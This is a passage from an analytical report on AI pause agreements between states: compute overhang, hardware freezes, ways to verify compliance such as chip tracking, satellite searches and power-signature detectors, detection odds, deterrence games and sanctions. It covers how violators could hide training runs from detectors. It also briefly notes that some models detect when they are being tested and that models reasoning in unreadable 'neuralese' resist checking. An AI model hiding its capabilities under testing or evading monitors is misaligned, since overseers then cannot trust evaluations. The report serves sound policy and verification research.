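The speeds depend heavily on the factor of five. If the pace of research grew only with the square root of compute, a surge in 2033 would be ten times faster and last about five weeks, and a surge in 2040 would be 100 times faster and last about four days. But the square-root rule probably understates how much compute speeds up research if AI does the research, because more chips would then also mean more researchers.

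A reader of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objected that some steps, such as an experiment that needs a week to show a result, take a fixed time however much compute is available. If such waiting makes up 5% of the original year, the surge would last about a month in 2033 and 19 days in 2040. Nineteen days is much longer than Davidson's estimate for 2040, but still very little time for governments to agree on a response.

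How much the extra speed matters depends on how dangerous AI would have been without the agreement. Davidson writes that if a surge was coming anyway and was 99% likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster could hardly make things worse. But if compute in 2030 would have been too scarce for any surge, and the risk of extinction was 10%, the agreement could create a new danger by adding compute.

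### Stopping hardware first

Davidson leans towards the opposite order, in which governments would first ban building new computing capacity and chip factories, and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. If such an agreement collapsed, there would be far less unused compute to drive a surge.

Capabilities that come from more compute are probably safer than those that come from new methods. Developers with plenty of chips can run very large models that reason in ordinary language, which people can read and check for signs of bad intentions. A shortage of chips gives developers more reason to use smaller models that reason in "neuralese", strings of internal numbers that people cannot read. Forethought calls this difference "a big deal", but adds that researchers will eventually have to learn to make such models safe.

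Software is also easier to steal than a data centre, so each new method might help secret projects. Davidson suggests tightening security and favouring methods that work only on large clusters. Companies could also design their software and chips together so that the software runs badly on anyone else's hardware.

His main argument for stopping hardware first is that governments could change their minds. If they found they could not make the new software safe, they could allow more data centres, though these would take time to build. If they had instead let compute grow and then found they could not detect violations quickly enough, they would have to destroy data centres and factories worth enormous sums, which few governments would be willing to do.

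The AI Futures Project still prefers growth in compute for its own plan, provided each side can destroy the other's chips. It also welcomes a side effect of compulsory publication: companies have less reason to pay for research their rivals will get for free. But one contributor to the scenario favours heavy restrictions on the supply of compute and estimates, without giving a calculation, that in many possible futures these alone would gain 15 to 30 years.

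One participant in the discussion wanted governments to go further and destroy many existing chips, the chip factories and the machines that equip them. The participant estimated that if the agreement later failed, rebuilding the industry and training frontier models again would take 10 to 20 years. A member of the group that wrote the scenario replied that this idea might be as good as the group's own plan or better, but mainly worried that a secret stock of 100,000 chips would give its owner a much greater advantage if hardly anyone else had chips.

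Whether to let compute grow or stop hardware first depends largely on how long an agreement will last. If governments could be confident that it would hold, letting compute grow would make sense, because they would get safer models and never face the surge in progress when a pause ends. With a 50% chance of failure before 2040, the case for stopping hardware first is much stronger.

### How quickly companies could build and use large clusters

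Money alone cannot produce a giant cluster overnight. Epoch AI estimated how long companies have to wait for compute at different scales.

| What the company has to do | Investment | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 to 30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
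| Expand an existing chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year, though Epoch AI thinks it could be as little as four months. Companies in a hurry can also beat these times. xAI finished its Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days instead of the usual one to two years.

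These waiting times slow a restart only if the pause stopped construction. After a long hardware freeze, companies could not immediately return to fivefold growth, so the delay would be longer than the seven months in the example. If an agreement bans only training, construction can continue, so the data centres are ready when the agreement ends and companies can begin a much larger training run the same day.

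*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an essay from August 2023, replies that even a ban on training would slow chip production, because AI companies would want fewer chips and manufacturers would invest less in making and improving them. Fewer people would also enter the field. Since progress needs all of these inputs, stored chips alone would not return it to its old path.

In the comments, a reader imagined a three-year pause in which chips and methods each improved 64-fold and companies became willing to spend eight times as much on a single run, for a combined 32,000-fold jump in effective compute. This implies that chips and spending would raise training compute eightfold a year during the pause, faster than the fivefold growth companies have managed without one. If compute grew fivefold a year and methods improved threefold a year, the jump would still be about 3,400-fold.

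Commenters also doubted that demand for chips would fall much, because people would still use existing models. This seems right for a pause that covers only training, and especially for the AI Futures Project's version, in which companies must devote all their compute to outside customers. Chip makers might sell more if those customers kept finding new uses for the models. The argument from lower demand is more convincing for a long pause that investors expect to become permanent.

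### Ending a pause gradually

Governments can avoid a sudden jump by raising a cap in steps. AI Impacts recommends raising the cap gradually, or switching to safety tests for each large training run, rather than letting the cap expire. There is a precedent in research on recombinant DNA, which is genetic material combined from different organisms. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with it, and strict guidelines replaced the halt after a conference at Asilomar the next year. Some of these guidelines have since become looser, but the rules are still stricter than before the halt.

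A rising cap has to account for the efficiency gains researchers made during the pause. In the example, methods became three times as efficient in 12 months, so reopening training at its old size would immediately permit a threefold jump in effective compute. To avoid any jump, governments would have to start the cap at one-third of the old size. Raising it fivefold a year from there would return progress to its old speed and leave the delay at 12 months. Raising it 75-fold a year would make progress twice as fast as before the pause and eliminate the delay after another 12 months.

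A schedule for raising the cap works only while the agreement is in force. A country that leaves in a crisis will not keep to the schedule, so planning the exit does not protect against the collapse that worries Davidson.

### What researchers can do with the time

A pause that causes only a short net delay can still be useful if safety researchers use the time well. If companies stop training for 12 months and then catch up in two, researchers have had 12 extra months with today's models. They can still use what they learn about those models, or about how to protect them from theft, when training resumes.

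If progress catches up quickly after a pause, safety researchers have less time with stronger models. AI Impacts expects time to be most valuable shortly before models become dangerous, when researchers can see what such models look like and use them in their work. Suppose dangerous models are 12 months away, and the value of a month's safety research rises steadily until it equals k months of work on today's models. Without a pause, researchers do work worth 12 × (1 + k)/2 months. With a 12-month pause and a two-month catch-up, they do work worth 12 + 2 × (1 + k)/2 months, which is more only if k is below 1.4. If the agreement also freezes hardware, so that the catch-up takes about seven months, the pause produces more research for any k up to about four. If it freezes methods too, the pause always produces more.

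Nobody has measured k. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* points out that people who worry about losing time near the end often expect that period to last perhaps two years anyway. Researchers would then lose much time only if the overhang disappeared within months, or a year at most. The essay considers this unlikely, but it is quite possible if a ban covers only training and chips and methods keep improving.

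The calculation also assumes that the number of people working on safety stays constant, although a pause can free staff and chips for safety work. In Gan's model, if the first country to finish the takeoff could end the danger, most of the benefit of a 12-month American halt came from putting the freed compute into safety research.

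## What inspectors would have to detect

The delays calculated so far assume that everyone under a pause or cap obeys it. If a state secretly trains a forbidden model and finishes before anyone notices, the agreement delays that model only by as much as secrecy slows the work. What inspectors can detect, and how quickly, therefore determines whether hidden violations reduce the delay to months.

Verifying that the parties comply is separate from enforcement, which means preventing or punishing violations. A power meter at a data centre can only help with verification, but a few devices would do both, such as a chip that shuts down unless it receives a valid licence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) urges caution with these devices and suggests that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. Otherwise, whoever issued the licences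 could switch off a rival's data centres.

### Three tasks and a breaking point

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that inspectors must control every place with enough chips to break the agreement. They must therefore prevent anyone from acquiring new chips outside the inspected system, detect existing chips outside it, and keep the chips inside it from doing forbidden work, which the paper calls "preventing escape".

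Inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins, unless new chips keep leaking out, in which case they have to keep searching. Even perfect monitoring of declared data centres achieves little if a state can do the forbidden training somewhere else. Yet the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared focus most on preventing escape.

A method's enforcement breaking point is the compute threshold at which the method stops working. For satellite images, it is about 10,000 H100s in one place. Satellites will probably reveal the site of a violation that requires more chips than that, but they may miss one that requires fewer.

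Better training methods reduce the number of chips a violator needs, so inspections would fail sooner. Suppose a dangerous model requires 100,000 H100s running for six months today. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, 10,000 would be enough after 25 months and 1,000 after another 25. At Epoch AI's central estimate of tenfold progress a year, each tenfold reduction would take one year. Newer chips also make violations harder to detect, because the same compute fits into a smaller building.

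Some proposed caps are so strict that a cluster small enough to hide could violate them. At full speed, 10,000 H100s would reach a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP in 12 days, and 1,000 would reach it in about four months. Under the caps of 10²⁷ FLOP in two of the other proposals, the larger cluster would need more than three years. A stricter cap lasts longer, but violating it takes fewer chips, which are easier to hide.

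### New chips and chips already sold

New chips are the easiest to track. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of these chips, three firms make the memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors could count the chips at these plants and follow them through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre.

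This requires no new technology, but governments would have to reveal how many chips their factories make and who buys them. A treaty between the United States and China would also need the cooperation of Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and China would have to open its own chip factories. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, because it would be too large and complex. Barnett adds that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature.

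Chips already sold are harder to track because no central register of them exists. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, enough for ten clusters of 100,000. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might also stockpile chips.

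Inspectors could start by having each state declare its AI data centres and the number of chips in each. They would then visit, check a random sample and install cameras to make sure that no chips were removed. If 1% of the listed chips were missing, a check of 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes such visits as technically feasible now, but states would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most valuable buildings.

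Remote checks would be less intrusive. A chip could answer signals from servers in known places, and the delay would show its maximum distance from each server. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. But a state might tamper with the chip and fake its answers. In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that chips secure enough to resist this were at least two years away.

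Commercial tracking has since begun, though mainly to catch smugglers. Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that checks which chips they have and where. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about one in 200 of the chips in Epoch AI's count.

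The Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track their advanced chips, but it was still a bill in early December, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Chipmakers could do this through site inspections, sworn statements or location signals from the chips. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, found that location signals were the cheapest of these methods, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). The chip industry's trade association had called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable, but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could comply. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

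Knowing where a chip is also does not show who is using it. A customer on another continent could rent a chip that is where its owner says it is and use it to train a forbidden model.

### Data centres that nobody has declared

Inspectors can look for undeclared data centres using satellite images, electricity records, sales documents, informants and intelligence agencies, all of which are available now. But Koopmanschap and Barten found that the physical signs weaken quickly as sites get smaller.

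| H100s at the site | Power | What is visible from outside | Data centres at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of that size | About 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

A site with 100 chips uses about as much power as a mid-size commercial customer. The United States alone has millions of these customers, so such a site could go unnoticed among them. In one test, a program for recognising data centres found every site above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones.

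The threshold of 10,000 chips comes from this one small test and applies only to sites that nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. However, intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites than researchers can with public information.

Satellites can observe a state without its permission, but inspectors usually have to enter a building to settle a suspicion. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member state demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state. The other state has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded such an inspection.

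Military sites are a particular problem because states may refuse to let rivals see them, even if the sites contain no forbidden chips. Barnett therefore thinks a state must both track its own chips honestly and be able to convince its rivals that it has.

### What the declared chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to check that the operator's account of what the chips did is true and complete. One method is compute accounting, which compares the work an operator has proved with the work its chips could have done. For example, 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the operator can prove what 97% of those hours were for, the remaining 216,000 hours allow at most about 8 × 10²³ FLOP of hidden work. At that rate, the operator would need 13 months to exceed a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP.

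Inspectors could test the operator's records by rerunning a random sample of the declared jobs and comparing the results. This would require a separate cluster that both sides trusted not to leak models or data, and no such cluster exists yet.

Other methods reveal less. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a hash of all data that enters or leaves a data centre. A hash is a short code computed from the data, and inspectors cannot reconstruct the data from it. If inspectors later became suspicious, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the recorded hashes.

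Power meters are even less intrusive. In large training runs, the chips alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham built a detector for this rhythm in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). The detector found at least 96% of training runs when the operator didn't try to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

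They also tested eight ways of hiding a training run. Against the most effective one, the detector caught at least 87% of runs over a day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small experiments, hiding this way required two to almost four times as much compute to train an equally good model, so a violator would lose time even if it escaped detection. But inspectors watching 1,000 data centres would get about one false alarm a day, and other machines with a similar rhythm would also set off the detector. All the power data were simulated, so the method still needs a test in a real data centre.

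Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that record the traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer should provide largely independent evidence, so that a state that gets past one still has to get past the rest.

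The methods that rely on people could begin with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably evade the technical methods until researchers improve them substantially. Their study covers only operations that use thousands of chips for months, so it gives little reason to think inspectors could detect small clusters.

In the meantime, more access can make up for missing technology. A state could show inspectors everything its chips were running, or disconnect them and let inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. Disconnecting them would be the most reliable check, but the state would lose the income and services they provided. A state that wanted to keep using its chips would have to choose between revealing more and waiting for better methods.

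### Research by people and by AI

Forbidden research is harder to detect than forbidden training. About half of the innovations in Barnett's earlier study needed no more than eight H100s, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Testing whether an idea works in large models takes far more chips, so inspectors have a better chance of detecting it.

Scher lists 28 possible measures, aimed at secret projects, declared organisations, monitored chips and the spread of dangerous models and methods. For secret projects, he puts most hope in whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Governments could reward whistleblowers as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does. The SEC pays them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

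AI companies could have permanent inspectors, as American nuclear power plants have had since 1978. A treaty could also require them to register research plans in advance and let an AI program review all their code. The program would report only suspected violations, so inspectors would not need to read everything. But the inspectors would have to make sure that the program had reviewed all the code and that nobody had deceived it.

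Inspectors could also review training runs on monitored clusters for undisclosed methods. A secret group might still develop a better method on a few hidden chips, but it would risk exposure if it used that method on a large monitored cluster. This would limit how much the group could gain from its discovery.

A model that performs better than known methods can explain could also be a sign of secret research. However, current tests cannot show the most a model can do, and some models detect when they are being tested. Scher therefore thinks a surprising score should lead to further investigation but cannot prove a violation.

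Inspectors could already use whistleblowing, interviews and signed statements from employees, but most ways of monitoring chips need more development. States would have to identify their leading researchers and open records and code to inspectors. They might also have to open classified programmes to show that these were not doing forbidden research. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

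A ban could still slow research that inspectors cannot detect. Companies would stop funding it, and many researchers would not risk prison. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its previous level, but calls this figure speculative. Tens of thousands of people may have the skills to advance the frontier, so others might notice if many of the best disappeared into a secret project.

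Automated research would make secret projects much harder to detect. Suppose that each member of a secret project has a 0.05% chance of reporting it in any month. With 500 members, the chance that at least one reports it is 22% a month. If AI does most of the work and only 50 people remain, the chance drops to 2.5%. Inspectors would also have to monitor almost every cluster, because the AIs doing the research can run on few chips.

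Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially if AI can already do most of the research before an agreement begins. If that is right, it would be safer to reach an agreement while research still depends on many people.

### Why short projects are hard to catch

If inspectors have a chance p of noticing a secret project each month, and the months are independent of one another, the project escapes notice for n months with probability

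(1 − p)ⁿ.

If inspectors have a 10% chance of detecting a violation each month, it has a 53% chance of going undetected for six months and a 28% chance of going undetected for 12 months.

| Monthly chance of detection | Escapes for 3 months | Escapes for 6 months | Escapes for 12 months | Escapes for 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 89% | 78% | 62% |
| 10% | 73% | 53% | 28% | 8% |
| 25% | 42% | 18% | 3% | 0.1% |

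To catch nine out of ten two-year projects before they finish, inspectors need about a 9% chance of detecting each one in any given month. They need 32% for six-month projects and 54% for three-month projects.

Even these figures are too favourable, because the other parties also need time to act once they detect a breakout, which is a party's secret or open resumption of forbidden development. The response window is the time from the start of a breakout until the others can no longer offset it, minus the time they need to act. If a breakout takes six months to reach that point and the others need three months to respond, the window is three months. With a 10% chance of detection each month, they have only a 27% chance of noticing in time. If the breakout takes 12 months, the window is nine months and the chance is 61%.

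Combining several methods improves the odds of detecting a secret project. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had an independent 10% chance of exposing the project every month, it would have only a 15% chance of staying hidden for six months. In practice, the methods would not be fully independent, since a state that keeps its staff loyal and silent weakens all three.

A violator can also use fewer chips for longer. With one-tenth of the chips, a six-month project takes about 60 months. If the smaller site reduces the monthly chance of detection from 10% to 1%, the project has a 55% chance of escaping detection, compared with 53% for the six-month project. The violator gains much only if the monthly chance falls more than tenfold, which could happen if the site is below the size at which detection becomes much harder.

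But even if the smaller project escapes detection, it finishes 54 months later than the larger one would have, unless better methods speed it up. By forcing violators to work slowly, inspections can therefore cause a long delay without catching anyone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that verification and enforcement should aim to make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long.

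### A ban without inspections

The United States and China have not agreed on any inspections of AI. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, but it was not yet operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The same month, 22 political leaders proposed that the United Nations consider a body that could verify compliance with common AI standards. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* notes that neither country signed the proposal.

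The Biological Weapons Convention shows how badly a ban can fail without inspections. It came into force in 1975 and forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it created no inspectorate. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, a party to the convention, had a veto.

The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme as the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made civilian medical products. The programme employed tens of thousands of people.

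In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected a weapons accident, but the Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and no foreign inspector had the right to check. Detailed evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme reached the West in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in its Biopreparat network, defected to Britain. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed.

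That evidence came 14 years after the ban began. If that were the average time to detection, the chance of detection would be about 0.6% a month, and a 12-month project would have a 93% chance of going undetected. One case cannot establish a rate, but it shows that a state can hide a very large programme for years if nobody is allowed to inspect it. The Sverdlovsk accident also shows that suspicion is not enough, since inspectors with a right of entry might have settled the matter much sooner.

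The physical requirements of frontier AI should be easier to detect than those of biological weapons. Biological weapons programmes can use much of the same equipment as vaccine makers, and a small laboratory can do dangerous work. Training a frontier model still takes thousands of specialised chips from a few factories and a large supply of power. It will become harder to detect as training becomes more efficient.

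In other respects, a secret AI project would be harder to catch in time. The Soviet programme did not give the Soviet Union a decisive advantage over its rivals, so discovering it after 14 years was not too late. An AI project might need to stay hidden for only a few months. It might also have far fewer people who could defect, because AI could do much of the kind of work that took thousands of scientists in the Soviet programme.

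## Deterring violations and keeping states in the agreement

An agreement lasts only while each party expects to lose more than it would gain by breaking or leaving it. If inspectors catch a state training a forbidden model and the state faces no consequences, the agreement has not delayed that model. The same is true if a state can withdraw and start training the next day.

### When a violation pays

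Let G be what a state gains if it breaks the agreement and gets away with it, compared with complying. Let L be how much worse off it is if the other parties respond in time than if it gets away with it. If p is the chance that they detect the violation in time, breaking the agreement does not pay as long as

p × L ≥ G.

If a state would gain 100 from a violation and lose 150 if caught in time, deterring it requires at least a two-thirds chance of timely detection. With a 10% chance of detection each month, inspectors need about ten and a half months to reach that level. If any response after six months comes too late, they have only a 47% chance of catching the violator in time. Its expected loss is then about 70, which is less than the 100 it gains, so it still benefits from violating.

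This assumes that the response is certain to follow. If rivals think it will come only with probability q, the condition becomes

p × q × L ≥ G.

If q is 80%, the chance of detection needed for deterrence rises from 67% to 83%. If q is two-thirds, detection must be certain. If q is one-half, the expected loss is at most 75, so even perfect inspections could not deter a violation worth 100.

If a state leaves openly, the probability of detection, p, is 1, so deterrence depends only on how the other states respond. The state that leaves probably gains less than a secret violator would, because the others can resume development the same day. But if that is their only response, it may still prefer an open race to staying in the agreement.

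The condition also distinguishes a delay from a lasting change in competition. An agreement changes competition for as long as complying is each party's best choice when the others comply. Suppose the chance of timely detection starts at 80% and falls to 60% after four years because forbidden projects need fewer chips. With the same gain and loss, the expected loss from a violation falls from 120 to 90, and the parties have reason to race again. The agreement gained time but lacked durable enforcement, meaning detection and penalties that keep compliance in each party's interest for the whole term.

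Reducing the gain from a violation works as well as increasing the penalty. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements by how much the first state to defect would raise its chance of winning the race. The smaller that increase, the more stable the agreement. An agreement is also more stable if it greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe, because a defector then gives up more of its own safety.

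### A game with costly monitoring

Gan builds these ideas into a game between a leading country and a follower. The leader proposes how much monitoring the two countries will buy. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, each pays in advance and then decides whether to pause or to advance in secret. If monitoring exposes a secret advance in time, the other country can stay paused or resume development, and resuming turns the secret advance into an open race.

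In Gan's main example, both countries have the same payoffs, shown here before the cost of monitoring.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

To get these numbers, Gan values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4, which the countries split equally unless only one advances AI. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. If both pause, for example, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both advance and get 1.0.

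A secret advance raises a country's payoff by 0.7, from 2.5 to 3.2. If the rival finds out in time and resumes development, the payoff drops by 2.2, from 3.2 to 1.0. Monitoring therefore deters a breakout if the chance of timely detection is at least 0.7/2.2, or 32%. If monitoring would expose a secret project m times a month on average, and the response window is w months, that requires

m ≥ 0.383/w.

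At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, so monitoring that takes 31 months on average to expose a project is enough to deter one. This is a modest standard, since a country that broke out anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that chance to 10% would take six times as much monitoring.

Neither country has to join, so monitoring must also cost each country less than it gains from cooperating. Each country's payoff is 1.5 higher in a mutual pause than in a race, and monitoring that produces m findings a month costs each of them 27 × m. They will therefore accept monitoring that produces at most 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, monitoring takes 6.89 months to reach a 32% chance of detection, a period Gan calls the critical window. If a country has less time than this to respond, the monitoring needed to deter its rival costs more than the agreement is worth.

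Even when these conditions hold, cooperation is only one possible outcome. If each country expects the other to advance, both still race.

### Why the response window shrinks

In Gan's example, the capability gap stays the same throughout the pause, but both countries keep adding chips. A secret project that starts later therefore has more compute and takes less time to catch up with the halted leader.

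| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Findings needed per month | Value of cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

From month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below the critical window, the agreement no longer serves both countries' interests. By month 24, both countries would refuse to pay for enough monitoring because racing is worth 1.0.

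This date assumes that a country can respond as soon as it learns of a breakout. If restarting takes one month, the agreement lasts until month 14.8. If it takes two, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8. The planned 36-month pause would then be so close to ending that the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could overtake it. Doubling the cost instead rules out an agreement from the start.

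The countries can also extend the agreement by requiring the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. In Gan's illustration, this reduces the chance of a catastrophe during a mutual pause from 10% to 6.8%. Cooperation becomes more valuable and a breakout less tempting, so the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

When rivals are more equal, they have less time to respond to a violation. A follower with as much compute as the leader but six months behind catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring that follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, more than either country would pay for in the main example. The leader can also break out of the agreement, and Gan assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond. If that time also shrinks as compute grows, the agreement lasts only until month 12.4.

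These dates are not forecasts. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and Gan chose the monitoring cost and the risks of catastrophe for illustration. Gan also assumes that being overtaken is a decisive loss. In Gan's calibration, a leader that ignored a breakout and waited out the full 36 months would still finish the takeoff first, because the follower's own research is slow.

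The shrinking window depends much less on these choices. If compute grows during a pause, each side has less time to answer a breakout, even though the visible gap between their models stays the same. If the agreement also froze compute, Gan's equations would give a catch-up time of at least 12 months throughout the pause. Better methods accumulated during the pause could still shorten that time, but the model leaves them out. The shrinking window is another reason, besides the overhang, to limit chips as well as training.

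### How a higher capability limit shortens breakout time

Breakout time also depends on how capable the agreement allows AI models to be. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) defines breakout time as the time between a group's first attempt to build superintelligence and its success. The closer the permitted models are to superintelligence, the less work a violator has left, and the violator can do that work faster because better models are more helpful in AI research.

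Gan's 18-month takeoff shows how large this effect could be. At full speed, the leader needs 15 months for the first half of the range of capabilities and only three for the second. If an agreement froze capabilities at the start of the range, a violator in the leading country would need up to 18 months to reach the end of it, compared with three months if the freeze came halfway.

If inspectors have a 10% chance of detecting the project each month and the other parties need three months to respond, the lower limit gives inspectors 15 months to detect the violation in time and a 79% chance of doing so. With the higher limit, the other parties could not stop the project even if inspectors detected it on the first day.

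A limit can therefore be too high even if every model it permits is safe. Negotiators could instead decide how much breakout time they need and set the limit to provide it. They would need a large margin because nobody can predict research speeds well, and they would have to lower the limit if someone published a method that sped up progress. A limit below the current frontier would require deleting existing models, which is hard to verify.

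Destroying chips and chip factories would also lengthen the breakout time, since a violator would first have to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues decided against this because the world would lose the benefits of today's AI and because they think inspectors can track the chips instead.

### Sanctions and resumed development

Scher and colleagues propose starting with diplomacy and economic sanctions, then disrupting the forbidden development if necessary. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest revoking the licences that chips would need to operate, making the chips shut themselves down, or restricting trade. They draw on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose violators can lose access to civilian nuclear technology and face sanctions from the UN Security Council. But the United States and China can each veto Security Council sanctions against themselves.

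Chip sanctions work slowly, so a state that already owns enough chips for a six-month project can finish it before a shortage matters. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so part of this penalty is in use. It could ease the restrictions when an agreement begins and threaten to restore them after a violation. That would give China more to lose by breaking the agreement, but it would also let China acquire more chips that it could use in a violation.

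Sanctions are more promising against countries outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues think an agreement between the United States and China without global enforcement would last only until the next country caught up, probably in a couple of years. The two countries could delay this without having to punish each other, by jointly refusing to sell chips and chip-making machines to countries that stayed out.

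The simplest penalty countries can impose on each other is to resume development. This threat is believable in Gan's main example, where a country that discovers a breakout gets a payoff of 1.0 if it races and 0.6 if it waits. Racing regains strategic control worth 1.2 but loses 0.8 through extra development and risk. Gan also tested the much greater risks of the takeoff scenario, in which the chance of a catastrophe is 80% if both countries race from the start and 2.3% if both pause for 36 months. With those risks, the leading country would rather let its rival advance than join the race. The rival knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it.

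After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough for the threat to race to be believable, but the agreement then lasts only until month 10.4. Lower risk does not necessarily make the agreement last longer. If a full-speed takeoff in one country carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the threat is believable from the first day, but the countries gain so little by cooperating that the agreement lasts only 0.1 months. Halving the monitoring cost extends that to 5.3 months.

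When governments most fear an AI race, they are most likely to want a pause, but their threat to answer violations by racing is also least convincing. They therefore need a penalty that does not require them to build the AI they fear.

### Destroying each other's data centres

One such penalty is destroying the violator's data centres. Barnett thinks military force might be necessary in extreme cases. He recognises that leaders may be unwilling to commit to using it, but he expects that leaders who are worried enough to restrain their own AI development will also be worried enough to enforce the agreement.

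The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario relies on a mutual version of this threat. As Forethought describes it, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would run only while they received encrypted messages from the other country telling them to continue. If China detected a violation, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the American data centres.

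Tom Davidson doubts that this would be fast enough to stop a surge in AI capabilities, which might by then take only days. A violator could copy its models and methods elsewhere before it lost its data centres. It could also secretly disable the shutdown mechanism, use its AI to disrupt enemy forces and fly in troops to defend the data centres. He therefore suggests banning each country's military from the area around its data centres.

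His greatest doubt is whether a government would carry out the threat. The United States is deterred from attacking Russia because Russia would strike back with nuclear weapons. The same logic could protect a country that violates the agreement. If the United States broke the agreement and China destroyed its data centres, the United States would destroy China's in return. If China joined the race instead, both would keep their data centres.

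China would also damage its own chances in that race. In the scenario, it has about half as much compute as the United States by 2040, and only a tenth as many chips in storage that the other country cannot reach. Each side would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and robots, which make up most of the physical economy in the scenario, or the violator could quickly rebuild. Davidson points out that Nvidia's lobbying persuaded the US government to lift export controls on its chips, and he expects far greater resistance to destroying most of the economy.

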